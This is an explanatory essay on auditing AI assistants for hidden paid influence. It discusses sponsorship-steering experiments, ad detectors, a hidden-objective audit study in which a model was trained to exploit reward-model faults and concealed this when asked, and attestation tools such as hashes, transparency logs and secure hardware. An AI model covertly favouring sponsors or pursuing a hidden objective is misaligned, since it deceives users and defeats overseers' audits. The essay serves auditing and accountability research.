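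The replication's main criticism concerns measurement. Both studies used a second language model to judge each answer, for example on whether it disclosed the sponsorship. The replicators first rebuilt the experiment from its written description alone, and three details it left open each shifted a result by tens of percentage points. First, they limited the judge to 64 tokens. A judge that reasons before answering used all 64 and returned nothing, so the rate of sponsored recommendations appeared to be 4.7%. Second, the software looked for some models' answers in the wrong place and stored blanks. Third, the judge could read the private reasoning in which a model repeated the words "Sponsoring Partners" from its instructions. The judge counted this as telling the user, so the rate of hidden sponsorship was measured as 3% instead of roughly 96%.

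These faults were in the replicators' early attempts, not in the original study, but they show how a competent auditor could clear or condemn a model by accident. Even after the replicators fixed them, the measured rate of sponsored recommendations in the same 1,000 answers was 47%, 65% or 71%, depending on which of three judges they used. A regulator that set a legal limit on such recommendations would also have to specify the judge.

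The published numbers also need some caution. Wu and colleagues write that Claude 4.5 Opus brought up the sponsored alternative to 28% of poorer users and 50% of richer ones, but their results table gives figures from 56% to 90%. The replication presents its value of α for GPT-3.5 Turbo (0.81) as a close match for the original 0.86. But the original values all fall between 0 and 1, with several at exactly 0 or 1, so they look like probabilities. The replication's 0.81 is a logarithm of odds, equivalent to a probability of 69%. If the original values are probabilities, the two results are 17 percentage points apart.

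The payday-lending result is striking in both studies. In the replication, the two OpenAI models promoted a lender in all 200 trials and the ten open models did so in 958 of 1,000. To detect promotion, the replicators searched for lenders' names and phrases such as "payday loan", which would also catch an answer that warned against such loans. They read 30 answers and estimated that this inflated the count by less than 2%. Thirty answers are too few to establish that, because the true rate of false alarms could be nearly 10% even if the sample contained none.

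### What the request for a table did

The replicators then added a short request to the user's message and left the sponsor's instruction in place.

| Request added by the user (paraphrased) | Sponsored recommendations, ten open models | Sponsored recommendations, two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
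| Choose the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then choose the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The last request worked best. It combined a table with an instruction to choose the cheapest acceptable flight, and that instruction without the table worked nearly as well for the open models. The experiment therefore can't show how much a table alone would achieve. Price is also an unusually clear criterion. If someone wants a quiet hotel in Santa Fe, the assistant has to judge quietness from reviews, and a sponsor could influence that judgment.

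The model's input also included every flight. If an operator removes a cheaper hotel from the search results before they reach the model, the table will be neutral but will omit that hotel.

In both studies the researchers planted the sponsorship themselves, so the results don't show whether any operator has done the same. They do show that one mild sentence in a system prompt can change what many models recommend, so an operator wouldn't need any special technique to sell its answers. Wu and colleagues also note that they used only prompts, so their results don't cover preferences trained into a model.

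Ordinary quality tests would be a poor substitute for this kind of test. Tang and colleagues found that telling models to serve advertisements lowered their scores on certain benchmarks by only about 2%.

### Software that looks for advertising

Auditors can also collect answers from a live assistant and run software over them to find promotional passages. *Detecting Generated Native Ads in Conversational Search* (2024), by Schmidt, Zelch and colleagues, was an early attempt. The researchers inserted advertisements into answers from AI search engines. General-purpose language models performed poorly at finding them, but smaller models trained for the task did well. More than 90% of the answers these models flagged contained an advertisement (precision), and they flagged more than 90% of the advertisements (recall).

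In 2025 Touché, a series of competitions for research software, ran a task in which some entries inserted advertisements into answers and tried to avoid detection, while others tried to detect them. *JU-NLP at Touché* (2025) reports that one team's detectors scored between 0.99 and 1.00 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

Like the detectors that Heineking and colleagues trained, these learned from examples labelled for inserted advertisements, so they recognise promotional wording and not payment.

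A detector is more useful for deciding what to investigate. An auditor could run one over 100,000 answers and find that the assistant describes one hotel chain in promotional language far more often than its rivals. That chain would be worth testing with controlled comparisons, though the pattern alone wouldn't prove a deal.

### The advertisements in ChatGPT

To learn what a live product does, auditors have to collect data from it. In *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Brookings Institution, October 2026), Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa discuss who sees advertisements on the free and low-cost plans. Their large-scale analysis with Ro Encarnación, *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, appeared in August.

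Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* describes a "sock puppet audit", in which researchers create fake accounts and record what the system shows each of them. The researchers set up 91 accounts that imitated people from neighbourhoods with different incomes and racial compositions, and used 335 prompts. *CHO-Bench* (2026), a later study that reuses the data, reports 3,602 advertisements in 127,801 conversations in the United States, or about one for every 35 conversations. The 191 advertisers were mostly ordinary, and retail and information companies accounted for about 57% of the advertisements. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* reports a much higher rate for product recommendation requests, between 10% and 14% of sessions.

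Accounts from poorer neighbourhoods were more likely to see advertisements. Each additional $1,000 of median household income multiplied the odds by 0.98. Over a difference of $50,000, the multiplier is

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

so if an account in a poorer neighbourhood saw advertisements in 4% of its conversations, one in a neighbourhood $50,000 richer would see them in about 1.5%. The researchers found no significant relationship with race, but their sample was too small to exclude one. They also couldn't explain the income pattern, which might come from advertisers' targeting, from OpenAI's system or from differences between the simulated conversations.

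The study found that the advertisements were clearly separate from the text of the answers. This supports OpenAI's account of the layout but doesn't test its further claim that the answers "remain independent and unbiased". The reported findings concern who saw which advertisements, and none compares ChatGPT's recommendations with those it would have made without advertisers.

### From the advertisements to the answers

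The data could still help an auditor test the answers, because they show which companies pay OpenAI and which questions attract their advertisements. *CHO-Bench* found 109 questions that attracted advertisements from at least two brands. The auditor could start with those brands instead of guessing which of thousands of companies might have a deal.

An auditor can't tell whether a hotel's advertisement influenced an answer just by comparing answers that came with the advertisement to answers that didn't. OpenAI's system reads the conversation before it chooses an advertisement, so a conversation that already favours a hotel may attract that hotel's advertisement. Favourable answers and the advertisement could then appear together even if the advertisement had no effect on the answers.

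A better test would use the date on which a hotel began to advertise. Suppose ChatGPT named the hotel in 20% of relevant answers before that date and in 27% afterwards, while the average for similar hotels that never advertised rose from 20% to 22%. The second change captures whatever affected all hotels, such as a new version of the model. The change specific to the advertiser is then

(27 − 20) − (22 − 20) = 5 percentage points

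Economists call this method difference-in-differences. The result would be good evidence that something had happened to this hotel in particular. But a hotel that starts to advertise in ChatGPT may hire an agency in the same month to write web pages for AI systems, and that outside steering would produce the same five points. The auditor could partly check for this by looking at which pages the answers cite.

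Such a study would also have to collect answers from the product consumers use. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, researchers put 117 real shopping questions to the public websites of ChatGPT and Gemini, and sent each question to the matching API a fraction of a second later. On average, the website and API answers shared only 12.0% of their cited domains for ChatGPT and 14.8% for Gemini. Some of this difference is ordinary variation between answers, and the researchers couldn't confirm that the website and the API ran the same model. Still, an API is clearly an unsafe substitute for the consumer product, although most automated audits depend on one.

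That study recorded answers given to users who weren't logged in, but OpenAI introduced its advertisements for logged-in users. The advertising study had suitable accounts but concentrated on the advertisements. A new study could combine the two designs. Until one does, public evidence on whether advertisers affect ChatGPT's answers will remain limited.

Comparing different companies' assistants is not a reliable way to detect paid influence. ChatGPT expressed a personal preference, such as "my pick", in 79% of the answers that recommended products, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for Google's AI Overviews. An auditor who treated enthusiasm as a sign of payment would suspect ChatGPT, but this is probably just its usual style.

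Paid influence may also reach an assistant through the outside tools it uses. *Ads for Agents* (2026) examines tool servers that deliver advertisements to AI agents. If such a server is public, researchers can study what it sends without help from the assistant's operator.

### Changing the operator's own instructions

An operator could let an inspector remove a commercial instruction from the real system and run the same requests again, which outsiders can't do. *TourMart* (Liu, 2026) proposes a test of this type for online travel agencies, which earn different commissions on different hotels and flights.

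The test compares pairs of messages about the same travel package. For one message, a language model, told that it is selling for commission, writes a recommendation. The other is a plain template that lists the facts. A second model plays the traveller, reads each version and rates how suitable, trustworthy, risky and urgent the offer seems. A fixed formula turns those ratings into a decision to accept or reject. Since the traveller and the package stay the same, only the message can change the decision.

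With one model as the traveller, the sales message increased acceptance by 7.69 percentage points, a net gain of 11 in 143 pairs. With another the gain was 3.50 points, too small to be conclusive, so Liu extended the test to 270 pairs. Eight travellers accepted the package only after the sales message, and none accepted it only after the template. If the message made no difference, each of those eight changes would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of all eight going in the same direction would be

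2 × (1/2)⁸ ≈ 0.008

or less than 1%. Pairing is efficient because the auditor doesn't have to average out differences between travellers. With two separate groups, a three-point effect could take thousands of answers to detect.

Liu suggests that a company could report the result as "7.7 extra commission-steered recommendations per 100 paired traveler sessions". That figure would overstate the effect on ordinary customers, because the 143 pairs came from cases in which the traveller was already close to accepting. The comparison also mixes two causes, since a sales message is more persuasive than a list of facts and also serves the commission. An agent with no commission might therefore produce some of the same increase. A closer baseline would be a message from the same model, instructed to satisfy the traveller. The travellers were also language models, and Liu treats how closely they resemble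 real customers as an open question.

An inspector with access to a working system could avoid the first two problems by using a random sample of real requests and deleting only the sponsor's line. European law may make such access more common. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* notes that the European Commission brought ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act's rules for the largest search engines at the end of August 2026. OpenAI must therefore undergo independent audits, follow rules on data access for researchers, and manage risks to online shoppers. It is not yet clear whether auditors will see system prompts and commercial contracts, or only the company's own summaries.

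### Searching for a hidden objective

If a sponsor's preference is in a model's weights, deleting a line of text won't remove it. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights doubted that users could audit ChatGPT without access to its training data. An experiment at Anthropic tested how much such access helps.

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (March 2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden objective. Developers often train assistants with a reward model, a second model that scores answers. The researchers trained their model on invented documents about the supposed faults of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of those faults. The model came to give whatever answers it had learned reward models would score highly, including kinds that the second stage of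 training had never rewarded.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. They searched the data, tried to provoke revealing behaviour and used sparse autoencoders, tools that break down a model's internal activity into parts that people can often interpret. The fourth team could only query the model through an API and did not find the objective.

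The model added chocolate to unlikely recipes because of something it had learned in training, which had nothing to do with confectioners. An auditor who saw only the answers might suspect that a confectioner had paid for the mentions, and could find the real cause only by investigating what the model had learned.

Four teams are too few to measure how much access helps. The unsuccessful team had neither the weights nor the data, so its failure can't show which mattered more, and it may also have been less lucky or less skilled. The training data were also unusually helpful, because they included documents that explained the objective in plain words. A hotel chain that paid for fine-tuning would more likely supply thousands of individually reasonable sample answers about holidays that mentioned its hotels a little too often.

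Later work has used AI agents as auditors, so an investigation can be repeated many times. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave an agent the same model to investigate. The agent found the hidden objective in 13% of single investigations, and combining the findings of many parallel investigations raised the success rate to 42%.

*AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, widened the test to 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including flattery and secret political loyalties. The models did not admit to the behaviour when asked. Success depended heavily on the training method. Agents more easily uncovered behaviour that a model had learned from documents describing it than behaviour learned from examples, and training on sponsored sample answers would resemble the second method. Tools for looking inside the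 models sometimes helped, but the agents did best with tools that generated many varied questions. Access to the weights therefore helps today's automated auditors less than the 2025 result might suggest.

### What a clean result is worth

When auditors find no evidence of paid influence, the kinds they can rule out depend on what they could change or inspect.

| Access | What a careful audit could rule out | What could remain |
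|---|---|---|
| The public website | A large change in the tested answers after a company starts to advertise | Small effects, older deals, and deals limited to other countries, users or questions |
| The model's API, with a planted sponsor | The model's readiness to promote under the tested instructions | Any real deal, since the operator's own instructions are absent |
| The operator's prompts and retrieval system | An effect of a known instruction or paid document on the tested requests | A preference in the weights, or an instruction that the operator removed before the audit |
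| Weights and training data | Openly promotional training material, if the data are complete | A slight preference spread over many ordinary examples, or a later change to the prompt |

Auditors need contracts and payment records alongside all four. An auditor may find a strong preference for one hotel chain in the weights and identify the training examples that caused it, but still needs to learn who supplied those examples and whether the operator got anything in return.

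The success rates of the AI agents give a rough idea of how reassuring a failed search should be. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has a hidden paid objective, and that auditors never report one that isn't there. If an audit finds such an objective with probability s when it exists, then after a clean result the chance that one exists is

0.05(1 − s) / [0.05(1 − s) + 0.95]

For a single agent, with s = 0.13, the chance falls only slightly, from 5% to 4.4%. For the combined investigations, with s = 0.42, it falls to 3.0%. An audit that caught 95% of hidden objectives would reduce it to about 0.3%. Auditors can estimate s for their own methods by having someone else plant a paid preference in a copy of the model and checking whether they find it. Without such a test, readers of a clean report can't know whether the auditors would have noticed anything. They would also need proof that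 the audited model is the one that answers the public.

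## Logs and attestations of an assistant's objectives

Cryptography can supply part of that proof. An operator can publish fingerprints of its assistant's files, and an auditor who later receives a file can check that it hasn't been changed. Some hardware can also confirm which files a server has loaded. An attestation is a signed, checkable statement about the software, model or text in use.

It is less clear what the operator should attest to. The traveller in Santa Fe wants to know what the operator had set the assistant up to do when it recommended the noisy hotel, but no single file contains that information.

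### Five meanings of "objective"

A behaviour policy is a developer's written description of how its assistant should act. OpenAI's promise that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers is an example. Such a text is easy to attest, and a dated fingerprint would stop the operator from quietly rewriting it after a dispute. But the model may never receive the policy, so the attestation would establish only what the operator had promised on a given day.

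The system prompt affects the answer more directly, because the model receives it with every query, and it is short enough for a person to read. The operator's software assembles the model's instructions from several parts, such as standard paragraphs, the date, the user's country and descriptions of the search tools. An instruction favoring a sponsor could be in any of these parts, so a record of the standard paragraphs alone could omit it.

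The scores that steer a model's training, called its reward, are an objective in the technical sense. They may come from a reward model, fixed rules or human raters with written guidelines, and the developer could record all of these. A commercial purpose might still be hard to recognise in these records because, for example, a reward for answers that led to a purchase would favour sellers without naming any of them.

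A model's weights contain whatever preferences training produced. A fingerprint of the weights identifies them exactly, so an auditor could use it to confirm that the model under test is the one the public uses. But the fingerprint does not show what those preferences are, and searching the weights for a hidden objective is slow and unreliable.

Of these records, only sponsorship contracts can show a payment. But contracts exist outside the assistant, so no computer can confirm that the operator has recorded all of them, even where a law such as Magaziner's bill requires a register.

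### Hashes, signatures, logs and secure hardware

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a widely used one, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one comma in a system prompt gives a completely different one. Nobody has published a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash. An operator can therefore publish the hash of a secret prompt today and show the prompt next year to an auditor, who can confirm that it is the same text.

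A hash hides a file only if nobody can guess what the file contains. If an entry in a sponsor register contained only a hotel's name, a competitor could hash the name of every hotel in Santa Fe and look for a match. The operator can prevent this by adding a long random number to the entry before hashing it and giving that number only to auditors.

A digital signature shows who issued a record, but not whether the record is true. The operator signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A traveller who holds a signed answer can prove that the operator gave it, unless somebody has stolen the private key.

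An operator could also sign two versions of a register and show whichever suited it. A transparency log makes this much harder. Most such logs use a Merkle tree, which combines the hashes of all the entries into one. If a log has eight entries, the software hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves four. Repeating this gives two hashes and then one, called the root, which changes if any entry changes.

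To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the operator supplies three hashes: those of entry 4, of entries 1–2 and of entries 5–8. The auditor hashes entry 3 and combines the result with each in turn:

H(3) + H(4) → H(3–4)
H(1–2) + H(3–4) → H(1–4)
H(1–4) + H(5–8) → root

If the result equals the published root, the entry is in the log. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to this membership proof, so a log of n entries needs about log₂ n hashes. For a million entries, that is about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash.

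A similar proof shows that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's. The operator could try to keep two logs, one for regulators and one for users. Outsiders therefore need to compare the signed roots they have received, because two different roots for the same moment prove that the operator cheated.

Remote attestation uses special hardware to connect these records to the computer that writes the answer. When a server starts, its processor hashes the software it is loading and signs the result with a key that the chip's manufacturer has certified. The user's device checks the signature, looks for the hash in the log and sends the question only if it finds a match. The hardware also runs the software in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, where the operator's staff should be unable to read or alter the calculation. Users still have to trust the manufacturer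 and assume nobody has broken the protection.

### Checking a disputed recommendation

Suppose an operator adopts all of these tools. On 2 March it adds hashes of four files to a public log: its system prompt (version 41), its model, the software that finds and ranks hotels, and its sponsor register. On 5 March a traveller asks for a quiet hotel in Santa Fe, and the assistant recommends the noisy one. The answer comes with a receipt, a small signed file that the traveller's app saves automatically. The receipt contains the time, hashes of the question, the answer and the full context, and the positions of the four earlier hashes in the log.

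In April the traveller complains, and an auditor investigates in four steps.

1. The auditor hashes the saved question and answer and compares the results with the receipt. If they match and the signature is valid, the operator gave this answer and the traveller has not edited it.
2. The operator hands over version 41 of the prompt and the entries in its register about Santa Fe. The auditor hashes them and uses membership proofs to confirm that they were in the log before 5 March. If the operator had since deleted a sponsor's line, the hashes would not match.
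3. The auditor reads the register and finds that a hotel group paid for line 12 of the prompt, which favours its hotels.
4. The auditor runs the logged model on the same context many times, with and without line 12. The noisy hotel appears in 35% of the answers with the line and 20% without it.

The auditor has now found a payment, an instruction and an average effect of 15 percentage points, but still can't be certain what caused this one answer. By the same reasoning as in the earlier test of drug advertisements, the chance that the instruction made the difference is 15/35, or about 43%.

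The operator could reduce this uncertainty by recording the random numbers that its software used to select each token. If the hardware repeated its arithmetic exactly, the auditor could regenerate the traveller's answer word for word, then delete line 12 and generate another answer with the same random numbers. That would give one baseline answer, although software that used the random numbers slightly differently might give another.

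The same procedure can clear an operator of suspicion. If the prompt did not mention partners and the register listed no deal with the hotel, an honest error would be much more likely. OpenAI could have used such records to answer the questions about Peloton and Target, when it had only its staff's statements to offer.

Most of the information can stay private.

| Record | Who holds the full version | What the public can see |
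|---|---|---|
| System prompt and ranking software | Operator | Hashes and dates |
| Model weights | Operator | Hash and date |
| Sponsor register | Operator, with access for auditors | Hash and date |
| Question, answer and receipt | User | Nothing |
| Full context | User, in encrypted form that an auditor can open | Nothing |

The context needs encryption because it mixes the user's private notes with the operator's secret prompt. The register could be its own Merkle tree, so that the operator could disclose the entries about Santa Fe without revealing its other customers. An auditor would also want proof that no further entries about Santa Fe exist. If the register is sorted by place, the auditor can check that the entries on either side belong to other towns.

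Binkyte, Abuaddba and colleagues (2026) tried a small version of this in scientific writing, described in *Inspectable AI for Science*. They recorded how a language model helped organise notes for a literature review, published its settings, and replaced the private transcripts and timestamps with hashes.

Hashes can't restore a lost file. If the operator deletes version 41, the log still shows that it existed, but nobody can find out whether it contained line 12. Operators would therefore have to keep the files for as long as users can sue, or deposit encrypted copies with someone else. The law would also have to treat a missing file as a violation.

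### Receipts for existing services

*AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes receipts that existing services could adopt without changing how they work. AEX, short for "attestation extension", adds a signed field to the response from a model's API, linking a hash of the request to a hash of the answer. Chatbots usually send an answer in pieces, so the software hashes each piece and combines the result with the hash for everything before it. The recipient can then detect a missing, altered or rearranged piece. Users' software can also require a receipt, and a service that can't supply one should then return an error instead of an unsigned answer.

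One motivation is that some services secretly substitute other models. Guan cites an audit of 17 unofficial services that claimed to offer official models and appeared in 187 research papers. The auditors found that 45.83% of the access points they evaluated failed a test of the model's identity.

Under AEX, each company that alters a request on its way to the model can sign a receipt linking the version it received to the version it passed on. An operator that inserted a sponsor's line could use the receipt to declare the insertion, but an operator that wanted to hide the insertion would omit the declaration.

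Guan states that AEX does not prove the absence of hidden prompts, private retrieval or internal policy systems. It also doesn't prove which weights the operator used. A valid receipt shows that the issuer vouched for a connection between this request and this answer, so it is worth little if the issuer is dishonest. Guan suggests combining AEX with secure hardware. The hardware would attest to the software, and the receipt would tie that software to a particular answer.

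The receipts are quick to check, with median times between 0.5 and 1.5 milliseconds in five test scenarios. But all the tests ran on a single computer, with a simulator in place of a language model, so they give little idea of what a service with a billion users would have to spend.

### Published system prompts

Some operators publish their prompts. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on AI risks, compared companies in *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025). It found that Anthropic and xAI, the maker of Grok, published theirs, but found no such transparency at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. In *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison wrote that Anthropic was the only major laboratory to publish its prompts.

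These archives offer some protection against paid influence, since anyone could spot a line about partner hotels and ask who had paid for it. But readers cannot check whether the published text matches what the model receives. Willison points out that Anthropic's published prompts omit the descriptions of the tools Claude can use. In a travel assistant, an operator might use a tool description to specify which booking site to search. Willison obtained the tool descriptions by asking Claude for an exact copy, which is useful but relies on the model to report its own instructions correctly.

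xAI's archive shows how such a gap can come to light. The company began publishing Grok's prompts in May 2025, after somebody had made an unauthorised change that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, xAI said that the public would be able to review every change. In July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks, and xAI's explanation quoted a sentence from the system prompt about not being afraid to offend people who are politically correct. That sentence was missing from the published history, according to a post by Willison that Gruber (2025) reproduced. Willison also reported that Grok 4 Heavy, the most expensive version, would not show its prompt to a user who asked.

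The omission may have been an oversight. Outsiders noticed it only because xAI had quoted the missing sentence. If each answer had come with an accurate receipt containing the hash of its prompt, anyone could have seen on the first day that the hash matched nothing in the archive.

Hidden text can also affect audits. Willison (2025) described a hidden prompt in OpenAI's GPT-5 API that presumably took priority over developers' instructions. So researchers who write a sponsor into their system prompt may not control everything the model reads.

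### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple already uses a transparency log and remote attestation in a consumer product. *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple's 2024 technical description, explains how the company handles AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. Apple keeps an append-only log of the hashes of all the code its servers run. Before sending a request, the phone automatically checks the servers' attestations against the log, then encrypts the request so that only servers running logged software can read it.

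Apple also promised to publish the software itself within 90 days of logging it or when the relevant updates are available, whichever comes first. Researchers may therefore find a problem only after the software has handled people's requests, but Apple can't remove the evidence from the log without being detected.

In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that the system would also run in Google's data centres, on NVIDIA and Intel processors. Apple keeps a ledger of every machine involved. For components that an attacker could use to extract personal data, it requires attestation that relies on at least two independent manufacturers. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer, and InfoQ (2026) still described the Google version as a preview in July. *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC* (Stan, 2026) reports that the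 rebuilt Siri runs a 1.2-trillion-parameter model on this hardware. Remote attestation is therefore possible for very large models.

Apple designed the system to protect privacy, so establishing commercial neutrality would need further checks. Researchers can confirm that the software doesn't store requests, but they can't tell from the log whether the model favors one hotel chain. The phone builds the request, including the prompt, so an auditor looking for text inserted for a sponsor would have to examine the phone's software as well as the server's.

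Privacy can make a later investigation harder. Apple's servers delete the user's data after returning the answer. This protects the traveller's privacy, but if there is a dispute, the only copy of the conversation may be the one on the traveller's phone.

### Proving how a model was trained

A log entry for a set of weights doesn't show how any preference got into them. The developer could publish the training data, but outsiders would still have to establish that this data produced the model. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) argues that in practice users can't do this even for models whose weights, data and code are all public. One reason is that training twice on the same data gives slightly different weights.

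The differences come from rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, then loses the second 0.4 the same way. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. Processors add long lists of numbers in different orders, and the small discrepancies build up over a training run.

Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues at the company Gensyn (2026) solved this problem for a small model in *OPEN-1B*. They fixed the order of every calculation and every piece of training data, so that different types of computer produce identical results. They published the pretraining data, a copy of the model from every 100th step and a hash for each step. Anyone can replay a step on an ordinary computer and compare the resulting hash with the published one.

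Making training exactly repeatable slows it down. Pretraining OPEN-1B, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, took 29.5 days on 48 graphics processors. The reproducible software was about five times slower than standard software on the same machines, and hashing the model at every step reduced the speed by a further 22%. Because of this overhead and limited resources, the researchers trained the model on about a tenth as much text as a comparable open model, and OPEN-1B scored lower on benchmarks.

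A single auditor can't easily replay the entire run, so Donaghy and colleagues expect many people to check a few steps each. This works well if an undisclosed change affected many steps. At the reported speed, the run had about 86,000 steps. If secret material had altered 100 of them, auditors who replayed about 2,500 random steps, or 3% of the run, would have a 95% chance of finding at least one altered step. They would have to replay 95% of the run to have the same chance if only one step had been altered.

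A perfect replay wouldn't rule out paid influence. Donaghy and colleagues say that their method does not remove biases from a model. Promotional articles from a hotel chain would pass every check if they were in the published data, although an auditor could find them there. Zingg and colleagues say that a few malicious documents can be enough to give a model a hidden behaviour, and that the developer may have collected them unknowingly. The audit also covers pretraining, whereas an operator that wanted to favour a sponsor would more likely do so during fine-tuning.

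Developers who won't publish their data could in theory use zero-knowledge proofs, which let a checker verify that a calculation was done correctly without seeing the secret numbers in it. An operator would publish a commitment to its model's weights, similar to a hash, and attach to each answer a proof that those weights produced it. *NanoZK* (2026) splits the work into one proof per layer of the model so that many machines can work at once, and the checker compares the commitment with the one for the announced model.

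These proofs take too long for everyday use. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) tested an existing system on Llama-2-7B, an older model with seven billion parameters. Making the proof took 388.3 seconds and checking it took 2.36 seconds. If proving time grew in proportion to parameter count, a proof for a model the size of Siri's would take more than 18 hours, though models that large often use only some of their parameters for each token. The paper also proposes a faster method, in which the operator puts the model's intermediate results in a Merkle tree and reveals those along a path through the network. A check then takes 12.44 milliseconds, but each proof is about 3.4 megabytes and covers only part of the calculation.

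Proofs of a whole training run are further from practical use. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimates how long such proofs would take for models with up to 13 billion parameters, but only by adding up timings for separate operations on synthetic data. Zingg and colleagues consider this type of proof too expensive for developers. *VET Your Agent* (2025) compares cryptographic proofs, secure hardware and having several independent parties repeat the calculation, and concludes that none is sufficient for agents that depend on today's commercial APIs.

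### The argument for attestation

The case for attestation depends on five premises:

1. The operator has written the objective down.
2. The record is complete.
3. The record belongs to the system that produced the answer.
4. The model behaves as the record describes.
5. Somebody checks.

If all five held, an outsider could usually tell a paid recommendation from an honest error.

An operator can record the method and the money behind a commercial objective even when nobody has written down the purpose. A manager might ask a team to look after an important partner, and the team might choose training examples accordingly without recording why. But the request can affect the model only once somebody turns it into a prompt, a reward, a set of examples or a ranking rule, and all of these exist as files. Payments leave invoices too. The assumption that such records exist is weakest for exchanges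 of favours, such as a software contract that both companies understand to include better treatment in the answers.

Completeness is harder to prove. A membership proof shows that an entry is in the log, but it can't reveal what the operator left out, such as the sentence missing from Grok's archive. For technical files, secure hardware can enforce completeness to some extent. Apple's phones won't send a readable request to a server whose software is missing from the log, so they don't depend on a promise that the log is complete. An operator could extend this rule to prompts by having its servers reject any text without a log entry.

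No server can reject a contract that was never recorded. The law could require sponsors to file their own copies, so that both companies would have to falsify records to hide a deal. It could also require a named executive to sign the operator's register. Operators are unlikely to accept these rules voluntarily. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that the average transparency score of major AI developers fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, with training data among the most opaque subjects. The index changed its criteria and added companies between those years, but most of the developers it had scored before also did worse.

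Users have to trust someone to link the record to the running system. With receipts alone, they trust the operator, which is the company under suspicion. Secure hardware shifts that trust to the chip's manufacturer, an objection that Zingg and colleagues also raise about training on such hardware. Operators also have physical access to their own servers, and Apple does not rely only on the chips' protections against physical attacks. Still, the shift helps somewhat, because a chip manufacturer normally has no interest in which hotel an assistant recommends.

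Attesting the protected server leaves a larger gap, because it does not cover data that comes from outside. The model can run its attested software correctly on a biased list of hotels, so the operator would also have to attest any separate ranking service. The model may also read web pages that outsiders have planted, and a receipt can at most identify which pages it read.

The premise about behaviour does not hold in general. In tests by Wu and colleagues, an instruction to serve only the customer made two of the models promote sponsors more. An operator could log that instruction truthfully and still mislead readers. The premise is unnecessary if auditors test the behaviour themselves. The record is then needed only to guarantee that they are testing the same model and prompt that the public receives, and that they can remove one line of the prompt at a time.

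Few users would ever check a hash, but apps can do it automatically, and rare checks are enough to expose widespread cheating. Suppose that secure hardware produces the receipts and somebody checks one in every 10,000. An operator that used an unlogged prompt for 100,000 answers would have less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of escaping detection. If it used the prompt for only 100 chosen answers, it would escape about 99% of the time.

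Reading the logged software and prompts requires expertise, and experts need a reason to spend time on it. Apple offers up to $1 million for the most serious attacks on Private Cloud Compute, as AppleInsider reported in 2024. An operator could offer a similar reward for evidence of an undisclosed sponsor.

Supporters of openness can also argue that even a small risk of detection makes developers behave better. Zingg and colleagues acknowledge this but warn that it can give users a false sense of security. That danger is real if operators advertise their logs. A badge reading "attested" might persuade travellers that nobody had paid for an answer, even if the attestation covered only the server's software. Logs that operators keep for auditors and courts, without a badge, would deter developers about as well and mislead fewer people.

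Logs can also make it easier to hold an operator liable. Without a log, a person who suspects a secret deal may have to show what the assistant's instructions were months earlier. If the law required a signed register of deals, the person would only have to show that a deal was in force on a day when the register omitted it, which a leaked invoice could do. Even if the operator omitted the deal by mistake, or the assistant would have given the same answer without it, the register would still be false and the signature would identify who was responsible.
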